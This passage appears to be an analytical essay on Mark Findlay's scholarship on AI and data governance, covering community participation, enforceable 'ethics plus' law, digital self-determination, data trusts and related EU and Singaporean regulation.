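The announcement offers communities influence and a say, which are weaker than the power to decide, and leaves unclear whether a community could refuse a system. According to the announcement, people would come to see AI as a solution instead of a problem. A programme with that aim may have trouble when residents distrust a system for good reason. Findlay's own example was TraceTogether, Singapore's contact-tracing app, which he said had suffered from a lack of trust in its early stages. In January 2021 the government disclosed that police could obtain the app's data for criminal investigations, despite earlier assurances that it would be used only for contact tracing. Better explanation could not have fixed that problem, and the following month Parliament passed a law that limited police use of the data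 to serious offences.

The programme took its moral language from the *kampong* (Malay for "village") and the solidarity that Singaporeans associate with village life. In *Reflection on Wise Cities and AI in Community*, Findlay and Ong (2022) proposed that AI should help neighbourhoods collect and share local stories. They worried that planners of "smart" cities rely on instant sensor data that lacks historical context. A sensor might show, say, that few people use a bench, while residents could explain that elderly neighbours meet there each morning to check on one another. A planner who knew both facts would be less likely to remove the bench. Findlay and Ong conceded that people in poorer neighbouring countries might find such advice from rich Singapore superfluous or hypocritical, and said they did not oppose growth.

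Other work also favoured participation. Findlay and Shanmugam used Universal Credit, Britain's digital welfare service, to illustrate the dangers of top-down design for vulnerable people. CAIDG's list of publications, *Our Research*, includes *Robots in Community* (2021), by Willow Wong and Findlay. The university also exhibited the storytelling study at the World Cities Summit, as SMU City Perspectives' *AI in Community* (2022) records. The programme produced papers, talks and an exhibit, but there appears to be no public account of a community using it to change or stop an AI system.

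### From "sold out" to "ethics plus"

A community that can only advise needs some other way to make a developer listen. In 2017 Findlay described law's failing capacity to regulate, but his 2021 book, *Globalisation, Populism, Pandemics and the Law*, gives law a larger role. According to the publisher's description, he finds in law "a new and urgent relevance" for confronting markets that lack resilience. The book has a chapter called "Law as commodity" and another on secondary data in platform economies, so readers don't have to rely entirely on inference to connect his criticism of market-minded law with his work on data.

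In an interview about the book with Singapore Management University, Findlay said that law "has sold out" by concentrating on private property and markets. He thought it could recover, because fairness, justice and equity still lie behind it. A legislator could not work out what to enact from those values alone. A law that no longer served markets might, for instance, entitle a rejected loan applicant to an explanation because the lender owes her one, even if explanations do not make lending more efficient. Findlay left change to individuals and communities, and complained that people rely too heavily on experts.

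*Regulatory Insights on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Findlay edited with Ford, Seah and Dilan Thampapillai, is closer to legal practice. Its publisher presents it as a case for law's role in "giving institutional enforceability to ethics and principled design". The chapters listed in Findlay and Ford suggest how existing law might do this. Damian Clifford, Megan Richardson and Normann Witzleb write about data protection and sensitive inferences, such as a retailer guessing from a customer's purchases that she is ill. Thampapillai writes about unconscionability, a doctrine that allows a court to set aside a bargain when one side has exploited the other's special disadvantage. Without a legal rule like this, a company that breaks its own promise of fairness may suffer only embarrassment.

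Ford writes in one chapter that ethical AI frameworks lack governance, and the remaining chapters cover subjects from contact tracing to mediation and trade agreements. Rob Clark, who reviewed the book for *Intellectual Property Forum*, wrote that it raises many more questions than it answers. The book offers a set of legal tools but no single scheme for choosing among them.

Findlay addressed governments more directly in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Interviewed for Hirdaramani's *What will ethical AI governance in the age of ChatGPT look like?*, he said governments should stop relying solely on ethics frameworks and companies' willingness to comply. He pointed to the pandemic, when governments and companies shared huge amounts of data and many protections that ethical practice should have guaranteed "just disappeared". He thought countries were moving towards "ethics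 plus", or ethics backed by stronger legal controls. Chatbots made stronger controls more urgent because users were giving them information without knowing where it went or how the company profiled them.

Findlay applied the argument to AI Verify, a Singaporean toolkit that companies use to test their systems against principles such as fairness and robustness. He called it a good start but still too top-down, and warned that irresponsible companies could test only their good practices. A statute could prevent that by prescribing the tests, but it would also be top-down, so enforceability alone would not resolve the complaint he had been making since 2020. As a partial answer, he said lawmakers should draw on local ethics. A Buddhist country might put more emphasis on compassion, and Malaysia or Singapore on the kampong spirit. Hirdaramani points out that companies would then face higher costs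 to comply with different rules in different countries.

Findlay also believed that data subjects have power, because companies would collapse without their data. He cited Apple's decision to let iPhone users opt out of tracking, which analysts expected to cost Meta $10 billion. Users could exercise that power only after Apple gave them the option. This is also an argument for law, since a legislator can require every company to offer one.

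Findlay has recently turned to virtual worlds. The Living Library's *Governing the Metaverse* describes a 2025 book in which he argues that regulators cannot simply reproduce real-world laws and markets there, and calls for a "new law" to support safe digital communities. The Menrva Books description adds that he thinks law can help bring about change instead of defending existing arrangements, which continues the theme of 2021. In a review essay, *The Metaverse Is Not a Place Apart*, Perez (2026) finds the theory behind "new law" underdeveloped and says that Findlay's own analysis repeatedly undermines his division between real and virtual space. The criticism matters for AI because a system that screens job applicants affects people who live under ordinary employment law, and a regulator has more to gain from enforcing that law than from treating the software as a separate territory.

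### Can law reach autonomous systems?

All of this assumes that law can still control AI. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that advanced systems are escaping even the strictest legal regimes. The term "a-legality" comes from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl, who uses it for acts that resist classification as either legal or illegal. When a company copies books from the internet to train a model, a court can still decide whether the company infringed copyright. Veitch thinks the usual legal categories stop working for what an autonomous system does afterwards. He compares applying law to such a system to reading a criminal statute to a horse, because the system is not a legal person and the threat of punishment does not motivate it.

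Law does regulate horses, however, by making owners liable for the damage their horses cause. Legislators can likewise hold a company liable for its AI system without pretending that the system is a person. Hirdaramani notes that workers in Amsterdam have already successfully sued Uber over its lack of transparency. Veitch's argument is stronger when nobody the law can reach controls the system. He cites work by Botao Hu and colleagues on AI agents that manage their own money and run on blockchains, which are shared networks without a central operator. A court may be unable to find the person who launched such an agent or to have the agent switched off.

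Veitch's explanation for law's weakness is close to Findlay's. He argues that modern law protects property and markets, and so often authorises the power that people expect it to restrain. He even cites Polanyi's observation that the American Constitution put property beyond the reach of voters. Findlay thinks law can recover its older values, but Veitch believes that restraining AI would mean abandoning the legal forms that maintain capitalism, including property and individual legal personality.

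One of Veitch's examples supports Findlay. Until the 1990s, English law gave a man immunity for raping his wife. Judges and then Parliament ended it without abandoning property or legal personality. Veitch anticipates this reply but needs a separate reason why the privileges of AI companies are harder to remove. His best reason comes from Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official, who notes that governments buy security and surveillance systems from the same companies and are reluctant to reveal how they work. Nemitz has more faith in regulation than Veitch does. Tech Policy Press' *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship* reports that in their 2026 book, Nemitz, Matthias Pfeffer and Jürgen Pfeffer blame today's concentrations of wealth and power on three decades of under-regulation. If they are right, governments have not yet tried hard enough to find out what law can do.

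### Who speaks for a community?

Veitch also denies that modern societies share a single set of moral and civic values, and says that appeals to common values hide inequality. This objection applies to any plan to let communities set the principles for AI. *Kampong Ethics* (2022), a paper from Findlay's Centre, answers part of it. The paper follows the legal sociologist Roger Cotterrell in defining community as social relationships of trust, and it rejects both a universal code of ethics and the idea of a single Asian way of governing. Findlay and Ong similarly want communities to be open to outside influence.

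This allows for differences between communities but helps little with conflict within one. Suppose a housing estate is considering facial recognition at its entrances. Parents of young children want it, while migrant workers who rent rooms there expect guards to stop them more often. Each group may trust its own members, and a vote would go to the larger one. Anti-discrimination law can protect the workers even if they are outvoted. Findlay's turn to enforceable law thus adds a protection that his account of community lacks, although he does not present it as an answer to this problem.

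The residents may also know far too little to question the developer. One of Findlay and Seah's participants said that technicians have specialised training and no time for outsiders. Findlay has responded that developers should explain risks and benefits in terms people understand, but residents would still depend on what the developer chose to tell them.

An independent audit could reduce that dependence. In *Auditing AI for Whom?*, Zhang, Shanmugam and colleagues (2024) propose "community-centric" audits for Singapore, arguing that Asian cultures give priority to collective ideas of benefit and harm. Without needing to understand the model, residents of the estate could say which harms worried them, such as wrongful stops, and an auditor could measure how often the cameras misidentified each group. Zhang and colleagues discussed the idea at a roundtable with experts in AI, AI governance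 or auditing. The discussion ended optimistically, but participants also noted that it would be difficult to promote audits to local technology companies. Such experts can judge whether an audit is feasible, but the auditor would still need to hear from residents about what they fear. If companies are reluctant, the most important audits may never happen unless the law requires them.

### The European Union and Singapore

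The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closer to the enforceability Findlay wants than any voluntary code does. It bans some uses of AI, places duties on high-risk ones and enforces both with fines. For most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own compliance, so the Act still relies on self-regulation under public supervision, somewhat as Braithwaite's model does. People can complain to a regulator and, after certain decisions, demand an explanation, but they have no general right to take part in designing a system. The Act also excludes military, defence and national security uses, which Veitch cites as a case of lawmakers openly placing harm outside regulation. Its duties take effect in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for high-risk systems.

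Singapore enforces a data protection statute but has relied mainly on guidance for AI itself. Wan Sie Lee, an official at its media and technology regulator, told Hirdaramani that the government had chosen voluntary adoption to balance regulation with innovation. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, describe the country's framework as still evolving. Ethics and innovation may not conflict. *Ethical Engagement and Public Support for AI Governance in SG* (2026) raises the possibility that ethical concern leads people to engage with AI more constructively. Under a voluntary scheme, though, a concerned resident cannot make a developer run a test or publish the result.

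## Digital self-determination in place of data ownership, from 2021

Platform workers who receive their own data and residents who question an app's developer both gain some say over information about themselves. From 2021 Findlay developed this idea as digital self-determination, the capacity of people and their communities to help decide who may access data about them and how others may use it. The phrase was already in use, and the Swiss government, which had started a network on the subject in 2018, became a partner in the project that Findlay's Centre launched in 2021.

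In international law, self-determination is the right of a people to choose its political status. In psychology, it means acting by choice rather than on instinct or under pressure. In *The Paths to Digital Self-Determination*, Remolina and Findlay (2021) drew on theories like these to ask what becomes of the self in a society that depends on data. Their framework has five components: people oversee their sense of self online, govern their data, consent to its use, are protected against its misuse and can rely on its accuracy. In this framework, rights depend on duties, and the "self" may be a person or a group.

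Consent soon stopped being central to digital self-determination. According to *Executive Summary for Workshop 1 of CAIDG’s Studio for Digital Self-Determination* (Zhang, 2021), by November 2021 the Centre was presenting the idea as a move away from debates about ownership, rights and consent, and towards giving customers a voice in how firms use their data.

### The self in a data community

*12 FAQs on Digital Self-Determination* (Findlay, 2022) explains the term word by word. "Digital" refers to the online spaces where people manage data. The "self" is the data subject within her data community, where the data circulates. "Determination" means informed choice and a real opportunity to make decisions, with data subjects and their communities as "the first line of data access, management and use".

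Findlay treats the self as communal because he regards data as messages between people. For example, a patient tells her doctor that she is short of breath and that her mother had breast cancer. The doctor adds an interpretation and a laboratory adds a test result, so several people have made the record. If the patient releases it, she also reveals her mother's cancer, though her mother had no part in the decision. Findlay does not say where a data community ends, so the mother might belong to this one even if she has never visited the hospital.

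Findlay says his approach avoids the language of property and sovereignty, whereas in the 2017 book he hoped to restore property as a social relation. The two positions are closer than they sound, although this is an inference. On the relational view, a rule about who may use a record and whom they must consult first is a kind of property rule, even though Findlay has given up the idea of a single owner who can exclude everyone else.

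### What a data holder would have to do

Suppose a company asks a hospital for the records of 100,000 patients to train a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a later think piece, *Driving Digital Self-determination*, Findlay puts most of the duties on whoever has the most power over the data and wants to reuse it. At the start, those duties would fall on the hospital.

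The hospital would identify everyone with an interest in the records and keep a register of them. It would tell patients what it holds and what the company plans to do, and log how it informed them. All sides would agree on contacts, a means of communication and a time limit for replies. The hospital would regularly confirm that it was keeping to the arrangement, and the parties could appoint a data steward to make sure these checks worked. The parties would try to mediate disagreements early. In return, patients who trusted the process might check their records for errors, which would give the company better data.

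The state would monitor all this and could intervene, as in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation. The state has a smaller role in Findlay's 2022 answers, which describe an internal, consensual system with outside agencies perhaps "policing the boundaries".

Findlay accepts that digital self-determination may go no further than telling people where their data is. A hospital could therefore meet the minimum by writing to tell every patient which company has their data, without letting them decide anything.

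### Consent, ownership and trusts compared

Hospitals can often share records without asking each patient. European data protection law, for example, recognises grounds other than consent. The table omits those grounds and shows each approach in its simplest form.

| Approach | Who decides whether the company gets the records | What a patient who objects can do |
|---|---|---|
| Individual consent | Each patient, for her own record | Refuse |
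| Data ownership | Each patient, as a seller | Decline to sell |
| Data trust | Trustees acting for the patients | Challenge the trustees for breach of duty |
| Digital self-determination | Patients, hospital and company, by negotiation | Argue for other terms or seek mediation |

Stefaan Verhulst, a data governance researcher at New York University, has worked with Findlay's Centre on digital self-determination. In *Operationalizing digital self-determination*, Verhulst (2023) objects that consent lets people answer only yes or no when they may want to set conditions, and that it leaves individuals to decide on uses that affect groups. Suppose 80,000 of the hospital's patients are long-settled residents and 20,000 are recent migrants. If 70 per cent of the residents but only 20 per cent of the migrants agree, the company receives records from 56,000 residents and 4,000 migrants. Migrants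 make up a fifth of the patients but only a fifteenth of the data. The model may miss sepsis more often in migrants as a result, including those who agreed.

Ownership would let a patient charge for her record, but she would have little influence over the price or terms because the company can train almost as good a model without her record. A group of 100,000 patients acting together would have a great deal of influence. For this reason, *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) recommends participation as an answer to collective problems that individual choice cannot solve.

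Verhulst also opposes ownership because he considers data a public good. He calls it non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop others from using it. This is wrong for hospital records, which most people cannot see, and it conflicts with his own complaint that organisations hoard data in silos. He is right that data is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, so charging for every use could prevent research that would take nothing from the patients.

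In a data trust, trustees manage data for a group and owe that group a duty of loyalty. They could bargain for all 100,000 patients at once, and a court could hold them to their duty. *Terms of Care* (2026), a study of data governance in disability communities, records a concern that trusts may reinforce inequalities of power where data protection authorities lack resources. For example, if the hospital's managers chose the trustees, patients might need a well-funded regulator to challenge them. A data cooperative would give patients more direct control but take more of their time.

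Negotiation lets patients shape the terms as well as accept or reject them. They might allow the sepsis model but forbid the company to pass records to insurers, and require it to test the model on migrants before release. However, a trustee has a legal duty to the patients, while Findlay's negotiators have only the promises they obtain. Giving up legal rights to take part in such a negotiation would be risky. Marcucci and Verhulst's *Situating Digital Self-Determination (DSD)* presents digital self-determination as a complement to existing models of data governance, which is safer. Patients could negotiate the terms, appoint trustees to enforce them and still keep an individual right to refuse.

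### Data that several people made

The older German idea of informational self-determination dates from a 1983 ruling on the census, in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that individuals may in principle decide how others use their personal data. Jaume-Palasí (2018), in *Self-Determination in a Networked Society*, argued that this idea confuses autonomy, which concerns a person's will, with data, which is the medium in which people communicate. She compared claiming control over data about oneself to claiming sole control over English because one speaks it.

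Findlay can accept much of this, since he also treats data as communication and rejects exclusive control. His negotiations would balance one person's wishes against those of others, which is what Jaume-Palasí thinks autonomy requires. She doubts that governing data should be the aim, but her comparison with language is weak here. One person's use of English doesn't harm other speakers, whereas an insurer that has a patient's record might use it to raise her premium. That gives the patient a claim to more say than other people, but not to sole control.

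The relational view has its own difficulty when data subjects disagree. The patient may want to release her record while her mother wants to keep the family history private. Findlay makes the data subject's interests "paramount", but both women are data subjects. He would leave them to negotiate, and he offers no rule for what happens if they fail to agree.

### Who speaks for the patients?

Most of a hospital's patients have never met, and little makes them a community beyond sharing a data holder. Under Findlay's plan, the hospital manages the register of interested parties, so it has considerable influence over who counts as one. One of the research questions Verhulst lists is what part unions and community organisations should play in representing vulnerable groups.

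One method he favours is the data assembly, in which members of the public, officials and data specialists work out conditions for reusing data. The GovLab, Verhulst's research centre, ran one in New York City in 2020. He reports that such assemblies can help organisations secure informed consent from the public. That claim is too strong, because a small assembly can advise a city but cannot consent for its residents. A hospital could still learn a good deal from an assembly if it chose patients at random, let them question the company and published its reasons whenever it rejected their advice.

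Representation matters most for people who cannot refuse the terms on which their data is collected. In 2013 the United Nations refugee agency introduced a system at a camp in Malawi that uses fingerprints, iris scans and facial scans to give refugees access to food and housing. A refugee who dislikes the terms has little freedom to refuse them. Verhulst hopes that trusted intermediaries will negotiate for migrants, although elsewhere in the same article he expects digital self-determination to reduce the need for powerful intermediaries. Relying on intermediaries is more realistic for people with no organisation of their own.

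### Why would a powerful holder agree?

Findlay thinks companies may resist because they assume openness will cost them money. He expects them to gain from wider access and fewer disputes. He compares the expense with that of compulsory licensing, in which a government lets others use a patented invention, usually for a fee. By his account, compulsory licences made markets livelier and more diverse, which outweighed the patent owners' initial losses. But governments impose such licences because patent owners do not grant them voluntarily, so the comparison is a better argument for a legal duty to share data than for a consensual scheme.

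He also warns that outside regulation will multiply if the parties do not find a more respectful arrangement. A company will take that warning seriously only if it expects legislators to act.

Wider access could even strengthen the largest firms. Verhulst cites Dan Awrey and Joshua Macey on open finance, in which financial institutions share customers' data with other companies. Awrey and Macey expect open finance to increase competition at first, but think a few firms that combine data from many sources are likely to gain enormous market power later.

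### Trust and AI as ways of regulating

Findlay's other answer is trust. The short book *AI and big data: Disruptive regulation* (Findlay, Seah and Wong, 2023) has a chapter called "Trust as regulation" and another on digital self-determination. The trust chapter probably builds on an earlier paper, *Trust and Regulation* (Findlay and Wong, 2021), which describes trust as a force that directs relations within a community, and as a sign of healthy social bonds more than a result of following ethical rules.

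Trust does regulate in the broad sense. A patient who trusts her doctor admits how much she drinks, and a doctor who values that trust keeps the information private without thinking about penalties. Findlay and Wong go further and want AI to take an active part in building such bonds. That is harder to accept, because a sepsis model, unlike the people who build and use it, has no reputation to protect and no reason to keep a confidence.

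Trust is also a poor incentive for a company that profits from a hidden trade in data, as the delivery platforms do. Findlay concedes that openness about data use may damage trust until the parties agree on better practices.

The book's other main claim is that AI can be a means of regulating as well as something to regulate. According to the publisher's description, *AI and Big Data* proposes using these technologies to govern digital change for social good instead of to exclude people from markets. The International Network for Digital Self-Determination, which Findlay helped to found, quotes the book's aim of establishing AI and big data "as the solution and not the problem". Information looping, from the 2020 platform proposal, is an example of this approach. A hospital could similarly use software to alert patients whenever someone copied their records. The alerts would help only if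 the hospital reported every copy, including any it would prefer not to disclose.

The publisher promises "several informative case studies" but doesn't name them. They may come from Findlay and Seah's 2020 work on labour in digital economies and AI ethics, topics the publisher says the chapters examine. Both published endorsements, by Verhulst and by Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich, praise the case studies. Both endorsers' institutions belong to the same network as Findlay's Centre.

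### Withdrawing from a trained model

A patient may agree to share her record and later change her mind. Before a company trains a model on the data set, the hospital can remove the record. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in response to all the records together, so deleting one record afterwards does not undo its effect. *From property to power* notes that a model's "memory" resists erasure. The company can retrain the model without the record, which is expensive if the model is large, or use approximate methods that reduce the record's influence but may leave traces.

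Findlay's 2022 answers and his action plan do not deal with this problem. His approach could still help, because the parties could settle it before training. The company might agree to retrain the model every six months, leave out everyone who had withdrawn and retire the old version. A patient who withdrew two months into that cycle would wait another four for the new version. The hospital could also require the company to train the model on the hospital's own computers, so that the company never held a copy of the records.

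Even after the patient withdrew, the hospital could still use the model to calculate her risk of sepsis, as it could if her record had never been in the training data. Zhang (2022), in *Executive Summary for Workshop 2 of CAIDG’s Studio for Digital Self-Determination*, reports that participants left open whether people should have the same control over such inferences as over their personal data.

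### From workshops to a Swiss roadmap

That workshop was one of three on open finance that Findlay's Centre organised with participants from Singapore and Switzerland. Zhang mentions bankers, financial technology firms and regulators, but no customers. The participants defined digital self-determination differently. At the opening workshop, one view was that it is an economic branch of the German idea without the status of a constitutional right. Another was that it means a person or company can obtain and use a copy of their data. By May 2022 the group thought the idea might still be a long way from mainstream discussion in open finance.

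Sara Marcucci and Roshni Singh then wrote six use cases in 2024, according to the International Network for Digital Self-Determination's *Empowering Our Digital Journey*. The cases covered migrants, open finance, mobile money, education, tourism in Lucerne and disability. The network's summary of the finance case, *New Use Case Digital Self-Determination and Open Finance*, recommends data stewards inside financial institutions and portals where customers control the flow of their data. The summary reports no trial results, so it isn't evidence that the idea works.

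Switzerland has gone further, with a government report in March 2022 proposing a voluntary code of conduct for data spaces, shared systems through which organisations exchange data under common rules. In *A Roadmap for Digital Self-Determination in Data Spaces*, Verhulst, Zable and colleagues (2026) found that the idea had remained "largely conceptual" there. They propose that operators set up a governing structure, ask people what they expect, write those expectations into contracts and technical controls, and keep testing the result. An appendix, The GovLab's *Options for Stress Testing Digital Self-Determination*, suggests checking how the arrangements perform during events such as a security incident or a disputed decision.

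The roadmap also includes a model data-sharing agreement, which addresses Findlay's concern about enforcement. If patients objected to insurers seeing their records, the hospital could ban this in its contract with the sepsis company and sue if the company broke the ban. But patients who had not signed the contract might be unable to sue, so it should also set out what they can do if the hospital fails to act.

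### What the EU Data Act gives users

The EU Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025. It covers data from connected products, such as cars, fitness trackers and insulin pumps. The user, a person or company that owns, rents or leases the product, can obtain this data free of charge and have it sent to another firm. The firm that holds the data, often the manufacturer, needs a contract with the user before it can use the non-personal data. It can refuse to release trade secrets only in limited circumstances, and nobody may use the data to develop a competing product.

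Like Findlay's proposal, the Act opens access to data without making anyone its owner. Powerful holders have no choice but to comply, so the question of why they would agree does not arise. But the Act gives rights to each user separately and does not require manufacturers to negotiate with a community of users.

The Act would do little for the hospital's patients. A patient with her own insulin pump could send its readings to the sepsis company, but her doctor's notes fall outside the Act. If the hospital owns a connected scanner, the hospital is the user. The Act also generally excludes information, such as a risk score, that a company derives from the raw data through substantial work.

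Another EU law, the European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025, does cover patient records. From March 2029, public bodies will decide on most applications to reuse health data, including for training algorithms. Patients will generally be able to opt out without giving a reason, but opting out will not affect permits already issued. These bodies must cooperate with patients' representatives, but the representatives will have no right to negotiate the terms of a particular permit.
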